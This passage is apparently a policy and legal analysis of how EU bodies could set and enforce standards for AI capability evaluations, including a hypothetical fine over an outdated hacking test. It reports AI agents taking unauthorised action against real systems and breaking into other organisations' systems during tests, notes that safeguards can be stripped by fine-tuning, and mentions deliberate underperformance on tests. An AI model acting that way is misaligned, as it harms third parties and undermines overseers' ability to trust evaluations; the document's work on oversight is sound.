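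The 2024 directive limits the exchange of information to four years per document and aims for a review every eight years. According to a Norwegian government note reproduced in Europalov's *Industriutslippsdirektivet (IED)* (2026), in July 2026 the committee of member states approved new procedural rules that also allow partial reviews. These should help when only one technique has changed, but the process will still take years.

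The European Commission's *Evaluation of the Industrial Emissions Directive (IED)* (2020) called best available techniques "inherently 'backward looking'", because they are already in commercial use. The reference documents have a chapter on emerging techniques, but working groups were not very good at finding them, partly because the people who develop such techniques do not always take part.

Companies also have a lot of influence. Some people the Commission consulted said that industry participants can dominate the working groups. Companies generally supplied little data on costs, partly because of confidentiality. Most of the iron and steel industry declined to help when the Commission wanted to assess what the conclusions for that industry had achieved. The assessment found that those conclusions had affected only about 20% of the industry's processes. For large power plants that burn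 solid fuels, the forecast share of affected plants was 72%. The steel conclusions may have been weaker because most of the work on them predated the current procedure.

The most useful lesson for AI is that when authorities were given a range, they mostly set permit limits at the least strict end. In a sample of permits, only about 15% of limits were stricter. The 2024 directive now requires the strictest limit each plant can achieve. If a standard for AI evaluation allowed token budgets from 5 million to 50 million, many providers would presumably choose 5 million.

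Despite these problems, the European Commission found a high degree of consensus on the conclusions. Member states always voted in favor, sometimes unanimously. Emissions to air from the regulated industries have fallen substantially, although other laws and changes in fuel contributed. Environmental groups want the process to achieve more, and EEB's *Proposals for an EU BREF Process fit for the 2050 goals* (2024) called for adapting it to the EU's climate and pollution targets.

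### What it would take to copy Seville

Emissions are easy to compare because a gram of dust is the same in every glassworks. An AI evaluation score depends on the model as well as the method, so a chart of different providers' scores would not show whose method was best. To compare their methods, evaluators would have to try them on the same models.

They could use older models as a reference. Suppose earlier tests have shown that one older model can complete at least 80 of 100 hacking tasks. Five teams test it with their own methods, and it completes 78, 75, 74, 41 and 30. The conclusions could require any method to get the model to complete at least 74 tasks. Like an emission limit, this would set a level of performance and let the company choose any method that reached it, including a cheap one.

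A provider might tune its method to the reference models, so the bureau would have to replace them regularly and keep some secret. A method that works on an old model may also miss what a new one can do. The approach works only for abilities, not for how a model tends to behave.

Confidentiality would be harder to protect in AI than in Seville. Under the 2024 directive, companies' confidential data go to the Commission and to officials who have signed a non-disclosure agreement, while other participants normally see only anonymous figures. Anonymity works when the figures come from hundreds of glassworks, but with only a handful of AI providers, everyone could guess which one had used 50 million tokens per task. The directive also lets representatives of industry associations see named data in some cases if they sign an agreement, but in AI they would represent the provider's few direct competitors.

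### The German nuclear standards committee

Germany's Atomic Energy Act, the statute in the Kalkar case, requires precautions but does not list them. Nolte (1984), in *Rechtliche Anforderungen an die technische Sicherheit von Kernanlagen*, describes the legal uncertainty that followed. Of ten nuclear plants under construction in 1979, nine faced lawsuits, and the tenth faced one later.

Germany's Nuclear Safety Standards Commission (KTA) writes detailed rules that reduce this uncertainty. It has 35 members, seven from each of five groups: manufacturers, operators, supervisory authorities, expert organisations that assess plants, and other bodies concerned with nuclear safety. According to *Recommendations and other regulations*, a page on a German government portal, the KTA takes up a subject only when a uniform position emerges among professionals. Subcommittees draft the rule, and five-sixths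 of the members must approve it.

That comes to 30 votes, so six members can block a rule. The threshold is meant to stop the other members from outvoting a united group. It also lets the operators, who have to follow the rules, veto any of them. The manufacturers can do the same.

The KTA rules are not binding in themselves. *Safety Standards of KTA*, from the German environment ministry (BMUV), explains that they count as expert opinions given in advance. An operator that complies with them has generally taken the precautions that the state of science and technology requires.

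A KTA rule is evidence of what the law requires but does not define it. This explains why a rule that nearly all practitioners have to approve can be used at the highest level of the scale, even though such broad approval sounds like the lowest. If a new study shows that a rule is inadequate, the authority can demand more, and BMUV confirms that the KTA does not restrict the authority's power to do so. According to Nolte, the weight of technical rules as evidence depends on the composition and procedure of the body that wrote them. The legal requirement changes as science advances, so an old rule can become poor evidence even if no one repeals it.

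A veto over rules does not let regulated companies lower their statutory duty. If they block a rule, the authority has to work out the requirement case by case, and companies usually prefer a rule they can plan around. The objection to giving companies a veto does hold if officials lack the expertise to decide a case without a rule, because the veto then protects the companies.

The KTA is also slow. When the ministry wrote its text, only one of the KTA's 97 rules was under revision, although Germany was phasing out nuclear power and had less need for new rules.

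An AI committee on this model might agree fairly easily on how to record a test or report the number of attempts. It would probably struggle to set minimum token budgets, because the providers could block any figure they found too expensive. The legal form is easier to copy than the voting rule. A published expert opinion that courts take seriously, but can reject when it is out of date, suits a fast-moving field better than a presumption that lasts until somebody removes it.

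### A taskforce for evaluation standards

*GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (Paskov, Berglund and colleagues, 2024) proposed a dedicated EU body for AI evaluation. RAND, an American research organisation, published the working paper while experts were still drafting the Code of Practice.

The taskforce's members would be technical experts from universities, civil society, independent evaluators and public authorities. It could be part of the Scientific Panel, which excludes people who work for AI providers, or the Advisory Forum, which does not. If the taskforce excluded providers' employees, they could still contribute from outside.

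Its standards would have to promote four qualities. A result should be true of the test itself, not an accident of how someone worded the questions, and it should be a good guide to the model's behavior outside the test. Other evaluators should be able to reproduce the result and run the test on their own equipment without much extra work.

The second quality is easy to miss. Paskov and colleagues give the example of Meta's test of whether its Llama 3 model would comply with harmful requests. Anyone could download the model and cheaply remove its safeguards by training it further. Meta's test did not account for this, so the result was weak evidence of what criminals could do with the model.

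The taskforce would describe which experiments could demonstrate each systemic risk, and publish updated standards, for example every 12 months or after an alert from the Scientific Panel. It would also approve independent evaluators and audit evaluations done by providers, the AI Office and others. In return for confidentiality, providers would give it access to versions of their models without safeguards, and detailed records, including how many hours their staff spent on each evaluation. Its experts could do the most sensitive work in secure rooms on a provider's premises.

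The EU has adopted only parts of this idea. Signatories of the Code report their elicitation methods to the AI Office, and the Scientific Panel is planning its first work on evaluations. But nobody yet publishes the regular evaluation standards for the EU that the paper envisaged.

Paskov and colleagues write that the taskforce could fail if it cannot match industry salaries, is slowed by procedure, or burdens evaluators so much that they stop experimenting. The most serious danger is a false sense of security, since it would be hard to tell whether the standards worked. The taskforce's wide range of tasks makes this worse, because a taskforce that audits evaluations against its own standards is unlikely to notice a flaw in those standards. A separate auditor would be better, although it would compete for the same few experts.

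### Government institutes

Britain's AI Security Institute does well on expertise, independence and speed. Its experiments with token budgets and simulated networks are some of the best public evidence about which methods work, and it has no AI model to sell. It has also been open about problems in its own tests. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) mentions that the Institute recorded 19 events, across ten evaluation runs, in which AI agents took unauthorised action against real systems or people. A good protocol must therefore also specify how to contain the model during the test.

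Such institutes lack power. Schwab and colleagues examined 20 jurisdictions that have no leading AI developer of their own, including the EU, and found that almost no evaluation body had the authority to act on its findings. Outside the EU, none of these jurisdictions legally requires developers to evaluate their models.

An institute without legal power over companies depends on their goodwill for access to unreleased models. A company that dislikes the results can stop cooperating, which gives the institute a reason to soften its criticism. But the institute can still find out which of two methods reveals more without being able to fine a company, and companies may even show more to testers who cannot punish them. The AI Office can handle enforcement, using the institutes' published methods to decide what to ask of providers.

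The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science connects these institutes across borders, and the EU is a member. It would contribute most by having several institutes run the same test and checking whether they get the same result. An international group can easily settle for whatever all its members already accept, but this is less of a danger in comparing results than in negotiating policy, because a method either reveals the ability being tested or does not. Access is a harder problem. Schwab and colleagues cite a Chatham House study that argues meaningful global coordination is impossible as long as private companies hold the data on models' capabilities.

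### Independent evaluators and the companies' own forum

Independent groups can spread a method by giving away the software for it. METR has published a standard format for test tasks, and the British institute offers a free program, Inspect, for running and scoring evaluations. If most evaluators use the same tools, their results become easier to compare, even if no committee sets a standard. But a default setting could become normal practice although nobody has shown that it is the best choice.

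The main doubt about independent evaluators is whether they are independent, since the provider usually decides who gets access to its model. An evaluator that publishes harsh findings may not be given access again. Financial auditors have a similar problem, because the companies they audit pay them. Paskov and colleagues therefore suggest an oversight board modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the auditors of American listed companies. It would also help if the AI Office, not the provider, chose the evaluator.

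The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, has the opposite strengths and weaknesses. Its members know more than anyone else about testing their own models and could agree on a new method quickly, but a strict standard would cost them money and might delay their products. The forum could still help by publishing methods that would otherwise stay inside one company.

### When the people who know most have to comply

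All of these bodies face the same difficulty. Without the companies' experts, they may demand tests that do not work or overlook better ones, but including those experts may produce a standard that suits the companies.

The Seville process partly solves this by asking companies for their records instead of their opinions. A steelworks can't credibly argue that a limit is impossible to meet if the records show three others meeting it. Similarly, an AI provider could hardly call a budget of 50 million tokens impractical if two competitors used it in all their hacking tests.

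Opinions are also more credible when they go against a company's interest. An official can probably believe providers who agree that an expensive test is necessary, but should ask for evidence if they agree that it is unnecessary.

Records cover only what companies have tried, so the chart can't be used to judge a method that all of them have neglected. Somebody outside the industry therefore has to be able to try it. A company might also avoid keeping records that could lead to a stricter standard.

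### An arrangement that would pass most of the tests

These are rough ratings. They judge the Seville process and the KTA in their own fields, and the taskforce as its authors proposed it.

| Source | Expertise | Independence | Access | Speed | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seville process | Strong | Medium | Strong | Weak | Strong |
| KTA | Strong | Weak | Strong | Weak | Medium |
| RAND taskforce | Medium | Strong | Medium | Medium | Unclear |
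| Government institutes | Strong | Strong | Medium | Strong | None |
| International network | Strong | Strong | Medium | Medium | None |
| Independent evaluators | Strong | Medium | Medium | Strong | None |
| Frontier Model Forum | Strong | Weak | Strong | Medium | None |

No source is strong in everything, but the EU could divide the work. A small technical bureau could collect providers' evaluation records through the AI Office, which can demand them. The Joint Research Centre would be well suited to host it, because it already runs the Seville bureau and helps run the Scientific Panel's secretariat. The new bureau would compare methods on reference models, and government institutes and independent evaluators would repeat the most important comparisons.

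The Scientific Panel would vote on the results and publish an opinion every six months, including any dissents. Providers could comment but not vote. Each finding would lapse after a year unless the panel renewed it, so an outdated method could not keep its status just because nobody had reviewed it. The panel could start with a list of tests that are no longer good enough, which is easier to agree on than a list of the best ones.

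To give the opinion legal effect, the Commission could promise in its guidelines to accept any method the current opinion endorses. It would ask a provider that preferred another method to show that this method revealed at least as much as an endorsed one. The Commission could issue such guidelines without waiting for a harmonised standard.

This arrangement would lose some of the consent that makes the Seville process work. Companies accept its conclusions partly because they spent years helping to write them, and AI providers without a vote would be more likely to challenge the result. Providers would also have less certainty, because the panel might no longer favor a method it endorsed a year earlier. Outsiders would have to trust findings that rest partly on confidential records. The opinions would also provide little information about deliberate underperformance.

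It would also need more people than the EU now has for this work. EU-BRITE (2026) reported that more than 130 experts attended the final meeting on ceramics alone, while the AI Office's evaluation unit has about 36 staff. With so few staff, it would make sense to start with hacking, where the evidence is best and the tests go out of date fastest.

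## How would a dispute over an evaluation be decided?

By early December 2026, the Commission had not fined any provider under Article 55, and no court had decided whether an AI evaluation reflected the state of the art. A hypothetical case can show how such a dispute would probably be decided.

A provider tests its models' hacking skills with method A, which allows 5 million tokens for each of 100 tasks. In March 2027 a rival publishes method B, which allows 50 million tokens per task and gives the model better tools. An outside evaluator tries both methods on two older models and finds that each completes about 25 more tasks with method B. The evaluator also publishes its software.

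In September 2027 the provider tests a new model with method A anyway, and the model completes 41 tasks. The provider's safety framework requires stricter safeguards at 50, so the provider releases the model in November without them. The AI Office reads the provider's report and objects that method A was out of date.

### The request for information

Under Article 91, the Commission can ask for the documents that the provider had to draw up under Articles 53 and 55, and for anything else it needs to assess compliance. The AI Office may talk to the provider first. The European Commission's *Article 91* requires a formal request to state its legal basis and purpose, the information the Commission wants, and the deadline.

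The AI Office would ask for the token budget, the scores and the alternatives the provider had considered. By signing the Code, the provider also promised to justify its choice of method when asked. What the AI Office can ask is probably limited. In *Orkem* (1989), a competition case, the Court of Justice held that the Commission can demand facts and documents but cannot force a company to admit an infringement. If the same rule applies here, the AI Office can ask when the provider learned of method B, but not why it used a test it knew to be inadequate.

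Suppose the provider says it chose method A over method B because method B was too new to trust and would have added three weeks, and because method A made the results comparable with those for earlier models. If any of this is misleading, the Commission can fine the provider for the answer alone. If the provider doesn't answer, the Commission can send a second request and then impose a fine, as Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* explains.

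### What the Commission has asked so far

The real requests have hardly touched on this kind of question. The Commission sent the first on 24 August 2026. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports more than 30 recipients in the US, Europe and Asia. Many of the questions were about copyright. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, told Euractiv that the Commission had also asked some developers of the most advanced models how they prevent theft of their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor use.

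Evaluators' access is related to test quality, but an official who knows that an evaluator had access for three weeks still doesn't know how many tokens the model could use. Mätzler adds that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55, and these may have gone further.

A later set of questions concerned incidents in which AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. Officials said in a report carried by Euronext that both companies had told the Commission about the incidents before they became public. The Commission demanded information in October. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews report that the AI Office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient.

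In November the Commission asked for more information. According to Uuk's summary, it asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices, and whether new models were becoming harder to monitor. The question about risk assessment comes closest to evaluation methods, since a company might answer it by describing new tests. But nothing in these accounts suggests that the Commission asked either company to show that its tests were state of the art.

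Formal proceedings could begin in December or January, according to a Bloomberg report described in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing OpenAI's and Anthropic's replies. A case about agents that escaped would probably depend more on containment and risk assessment than on elicitation, so it might not settle what "state of the art" means.

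### Testing the model again

In the invented case, the provider's records show what it did but not what method B would have found. Article 92 lets the AI Office run its own evaluation of a model, either to check compliance when the provider's information is insufficient or to investigate systemic risks.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August 2026, lets the European Commission demand access to the model's weights, source code and hosting infrastructure, even beyond the access the provider's own employees have. The provider may not impose restrictions that materially impede the evaluation. The Commission can also make the provider switch off logging, to stop it seeing which tests officials run.

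Independent experts can do the testing. When choosing them, the Commission must consider any contracts they have had with any provider over at least the previous 12 months, and any shared ownership, staff or resources. The outside evaluator that confirmed method B might therefore be a poor choice if the rival had recently paid it for other work. The Commission can skip the usual call for applicants if it chooses members of the Scientific Panel. The provider can object to an expert, but the Commission may end the appointment on that ground only if the objection "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert does not meet the criteria.

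Suppose the experts run method B and the model completes 68 tasks. To be fair to the provider, they have to test the model version it released in November 2027 and use method B as it was then. If they used a version of method B improved in 2028, they would be measuring progress since the release.

A score of 68 is strong evidence that method A missed something important, but Article 55 regulates the method rather than the score. If method B had found only 43 tasks, the provider might still have breached its duty by using an outdated protocol, although the Commission would have little reason to pursue a mistake that did not affect the result.

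### What the Commission can order

Article 93 does not clearly allow the Commission to make a provider repeat a test properly, which would be the obvious remedy. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission can request measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, but Article 55 is not listed. It can also request measures to reduce a risk if its own evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk at EU level. Finally, it can request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

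The result on the 68 tasks would probably justify stricter safeguards. Without such a result, the Commission could not easily order a new test and would have to rely on persuasion or the threat of a fine. If the danger were urgent, it could order interim measures before opening proceedings, including keeping the model off the market. It would first need a prima facie finding of an infringement, meaning one that looks justified before a full investigation.

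The provider might prefer to settle. Under *Article 93*, if a provider offers commitments to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. The provider could commit to the stricter safeguards and to using method B, or something at least as good, in future. This would protect the public sooner than a long court case would. But other companies would learn little about the state of the art, because nobody would have decided whether method A met it.

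### The fine

If the two sides can't agree, the Commission can open proceedings and send the provider its preliminary findings. The provider then has at least 21 days to reply in writing, in no more than 50 pages. Annexes don't count towards the limit if they contain only evidence.

Three weeks is a short time for a provider to answer an expert report on its own model, although the Commission can grant more. The provider sees the Commission's file only after receiving the preliminary findings. The file might contain confidential records from the rival, which the provider's outside lawyers and technical experts can normally read in full but its own engineers can't. This protects the rival's secrets, but it also keeps the evidence from the people best able to find a mistake in it. That matters less here because method B is public.

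The maximum fine is 3% of turnover, which would be €600 million for a company with a turnover of €20 billion. In setting the amount, the Commission must consider how serious the infringement was, how long it lasted, and any commitments under the Code. It has five years to impose the fine. Each formal step, such as a request for information, restarts that period, but the total cannot exceed ten years plus any time the case spends in court.

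*Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* (ai-act-law.eu) says that the Commission can fine a provider only for acting "intentionally or negligently". In *Deutsche Wohnen* (2023), a case about GDPR fines, the Court of Justice held that a company meets this condition if it could not have been unaware that its conduct was an infringement, whether or not it realised that it was breaking the law. After six months, a provider whose staff follow research on AI testing could hardly claim never to have heard of method B.

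### Who has to prove what

The implementing regulation does not specify who bears the burden of proof, but it protects the Commission's use of information "necessary to prove an infringement", which suggests that the Commission bears it. General EU law leads to the same conclusion. The Charter of Fundamental Rights guarantees the presumption of innocence. In competition cases, the courts require the Commission to prove the infringement, and they give the company the benefit of the doubt.

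This differs from data security, where the CJEU made the controller prove that its measures were appropriate. The GDPR expressly requires controllers to be able to demonstrate compliance. Article 55 of the AI Act imposes a similar duty only on providers that follow neither a code of practice nor a harmonised standard. Even then, the Commission would presumably have to prove an infringement before fining them.

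The Commission does not have to refute every possible excuse in advance. In *Aalborg Portland* (2004), a cartel case, the Court of Justice accepted that some evidence requires the company to explain itself, and that the Commission may have proved its case if the company gives no explanation. Here, the Commission would have to show that method B was available in time and revealed more than method A. The provider would then have to defend its three reasons.

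Comparability is a weak reason, because the provider could have run both methods. The three extra weeks are only a slightly stronger reason, since Article 55 has no clause about cost or delay. The novelty of method B is the strongest of the three. The outside evaluator had tried it only on older models, so the provider could argue that nobody knew whether it would work on the new one. The score of 68 shows that it did work, but not that the provider could have known this in September 2027. The Commission would answer that the provider could have found out in a day or two by trying method B on ten tasks.

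If a second respected evaluator had compared the methods in the summer of 2027 and found no difference, the provider should win. Because of the burden of proof, the Commission can in practice enforce the standard against a provider that used a clearly outdated test, but not against one that used either of two methods on which serious experts disagreed.

### Which date counts

Neither the Act nor the implementing regulation specifies the date for judging whether a method was state of the art. In this case, the choice between the test date and the release date makes no difference, because method B had been public since March. It would matter if the rival had published method B in October, after the test but before the release.

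If a test were judged only against the methods that existed when it began, a provider could test a model early, wait a year and release it based on the old result. Recital 97 of the Act, quoted in gdpr.blog.hu's *Deep dive into the AI Act* (2024), supports using a later date. The recital excludes models used only for research, development and prototyping before their release, but adds that providers must comply once they place a model on the market.

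The best reading is probably that a provider must have an adequate evaluation on the day of release, allowing for the time it takes to adopt a new method. A provider that finished careful tests in September would not have to start again because of a paper published in October, and it would be hard to call the provider negligent for not doing so. But if the paper described a quick check that revealed a serious danger in similar models, the provider ought to run it before releasing its own model.

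A method published after the release cannot make the original evaluation unlawful. But the provider's duties continue while the model is on the market, and the Code requires a new assessment after certain changes. If the provider released a much more capable version in 2029, it would have to test that version with the methods of 2029. Even without an update, the provider could hardly keep assessing the model's risks properly if it ignored a new method that had exposed dangerous abilities in similar models.

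If selling a model without an adequate evaluation is a continuing infringement, the five-year time limit for imposing fines starts only when the infringement ends. A provider that kept the model on the market could then still be fined over an inadequate evaluation it did more than five years earlier.

Recital 97 is also central to a dispute about the real incidents. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) discusses whether the Act covers models that escape during testing. Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment, but Stanciuc notes that legal experts have questioned this. The provider in the invented case can't use the research exemption, because it put its model on the market.

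### How closely EU judges would look

If the Commission fines a provider, the provider has two months to challenge the fine in the General Court, the EU's lower court, and can later appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law.

In *Microsoft* (2007), the General Court held that EU courts in principle conduct only a limited review of the Commission's complex technical assessments. The judges check whether the Commission followed the procedure, gave reasons, got the facts right and avoided a manifest error, but they do not replace its assessment with their own.

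Even limited review can be demanding. The Court of Justice said in *Tetra Laval* (2005) that judges must check whether the evidence is accurate, reliable and consistent, whether it includes everything relevant, and whether it supports the conclusion. In *Chalkor* (2011), a case about a cartel fine, it added that judges must review the law and the facts in depth even where the Commission has discretion.

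| Question in the invented case | How closely the General Court would look |
|---|---|
| Can "state of the art" include a method that most providers do not yet use? | Fully, because this is a question of law |
| Was method B public in March 2027? | Fully, because this is a question of fact |
| Does method B reveal more than method A? | For errors in the evidence and reasoning, without redoing the assessment |
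| Is €100 million the right amount? | Fully, and the court can set its own figure |

Article 101 gives the court full power to cancel, reduce or increase fines. A provider that sues therefore risks a larger fine, although increases are rare. This power covers only the amount of the fine. If the judges think the Commission has not proved the infringement, they annul the decision.

The *Intel* case shows that a fine can depend on a technical test. In 2009 the Commission fined Intel €1.06 billion for rebates that it thought shut out a competitor. Part of its reasoning was an economic test of whether an equally efficient competitor could have matched the rebates. In 2022 the General Court examined that test, found errors in it and annulled the fine, and the Court of Justice upheld this judgment in 2024. The judges could see that the Commission had applied its test badly without devising a better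 one. A court could likewise find that the AI Office's experts had tested the wrong version of a model or miscounted the completed tasks. But the final decision on Intel's fine took 15 years, by which time an AI evaluation method would be long out of date.

### The Wyhl comparison

German courts faced a similar problem over a nuclear power station planned at Wyhl, near the French border. In 1977 an administrative court in Freiburg stopped the project because the plans lacked a shield to contain a bursting reactor vessel. A higher court disagreed, and in 1985 the Federal Administrative Court upheld the permit (BVerwGE 72, 300).

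The court held that the Atomic Energy Act makes the executive responsible for assessing scientific disputes and the risks that follow from them. The authority must consider all scientifically tenable views rather than simply adopt the prevailing one. Judges check whether it did so, whether it had enough data and whether its conclusions were arbitrary. The court also treated official guidelines on calculating radiation exposure as binding on judges, within the limits set by the statute.

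This resembles the restraint of the EU courts, for much the same reason. Judges can't run a reactor safety programme or an AI laboratory, and if they try to settle scientific disputes themselves, the outcome may depend on which court hears the case. But Wyhl is a weak precedent for a dispute about a fine, because it concerned the highest level of the three-level scale and a particular German statute, and the authority had not accused anyone of breaking the law.

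The roles also differ from those at Wyhl, where opponents of the plant were trying to overturn a permit, so judicial restraint worked against the people who wanted more safety. In the AI case, restraint would work against the company and in favor of the regulator. If the AI Office decided that method A was good enough, members of the public would struggle to challenge that decision in an EU court, because they would normally have to show that it concerned them directly and individually. EU courts are therefore more likely to hear claims that the AI Office demanded too much than claims that it demanded too little.

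### A fine under a standard nobody has written down

The provider's best argument might be that it could not have known what the law required. It could not have read in any statute, standard or guideline that method A was no longer good enough, and a company should be able to read a rule before it is fined €100 million for breaking it. The AI Office would effectively be writing the rule in the same decision that punished the provider under it, and the same institution would investigate and decide the case.

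The Kalkar ruling accepted an open term, but it is of limited help to the Commission because it was about permits. A company that misjudges the required precautions when it applies for a permit finds out before it starts operating, and can add the missing safeguard. An AI provider needs no permit, so it may learn of its mistake only when the Commission starts proceedings. German constitutional law also requires rules that punish people to be more precise than rules about permits.

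Still, the reasoning in Kalkar that fixed rules go out of date applies especially to AI testing. The companies left uncertain by an open term are also among those that know the most about AI testing.

EU courts treat a rule as clear enough if a company can foresee the consequences of its conduct with the help of earlier judgments and professional advice, even if the statute does not answer every question. The consultancy AC-Treuhand helped chemical companies organise cartels but sold no chemicals itself. In 2003 the Commission fined it only €1,000, because penalising a consultancy for this was fairly new. When the Commission later fined it €348,000 over other cartels, AC-Treuhand argued that it could not have foreseen liability, but the Court of Justice disagreed.

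The AI Office could follow the same pattern. In the first case about an outdated test, it could find an infringement, explain why, and impose a small fine. It could also avoid much of the problem by giving guidance earlier. Once the outside evaluator's results came out, for example, it could have told all providers that a test was inadequate if the token budget stopped the score from rising. A provider that ignored the notice could not claim to be surprised. A provider that followed it would have some protection, although the Commission's guidelines lack the force that the radiation guidelines had at Wyhl.

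The provider's own records may matter most. Suppose an engineer wrote in August 2027 that method B was clearly better and a manager replied that there was no time before the release. The provider could then hardly argue that nobody could have known the state of the art. If the records instead showed that the engineers had tried method B on a sample of tasks, found no difference and explained why they kept method A, the Commission would struggle to prove even negligence. Although this may give companies a reason to write down less, a signatory that can't explain its choice has broken its promise under the Code. Failing to read the published research is also a weak defence.

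This answer to the objection holds when a better method was public, others had confirmed it, and the provider had the means and time to use it. The invented case meets these conditions, so the Commission should win on the infringement, although the court might well reduce the €100 million fine in a first case of this kind. The answer fails if the method was secret, published shortly before the release, or disputed among experts. It also fails for tests of deliberate underperformance, where no reliable method exists. In those cases a fine would punish the provider for guessing wrong, so the Commission should publish guidance or seek commitments instead.
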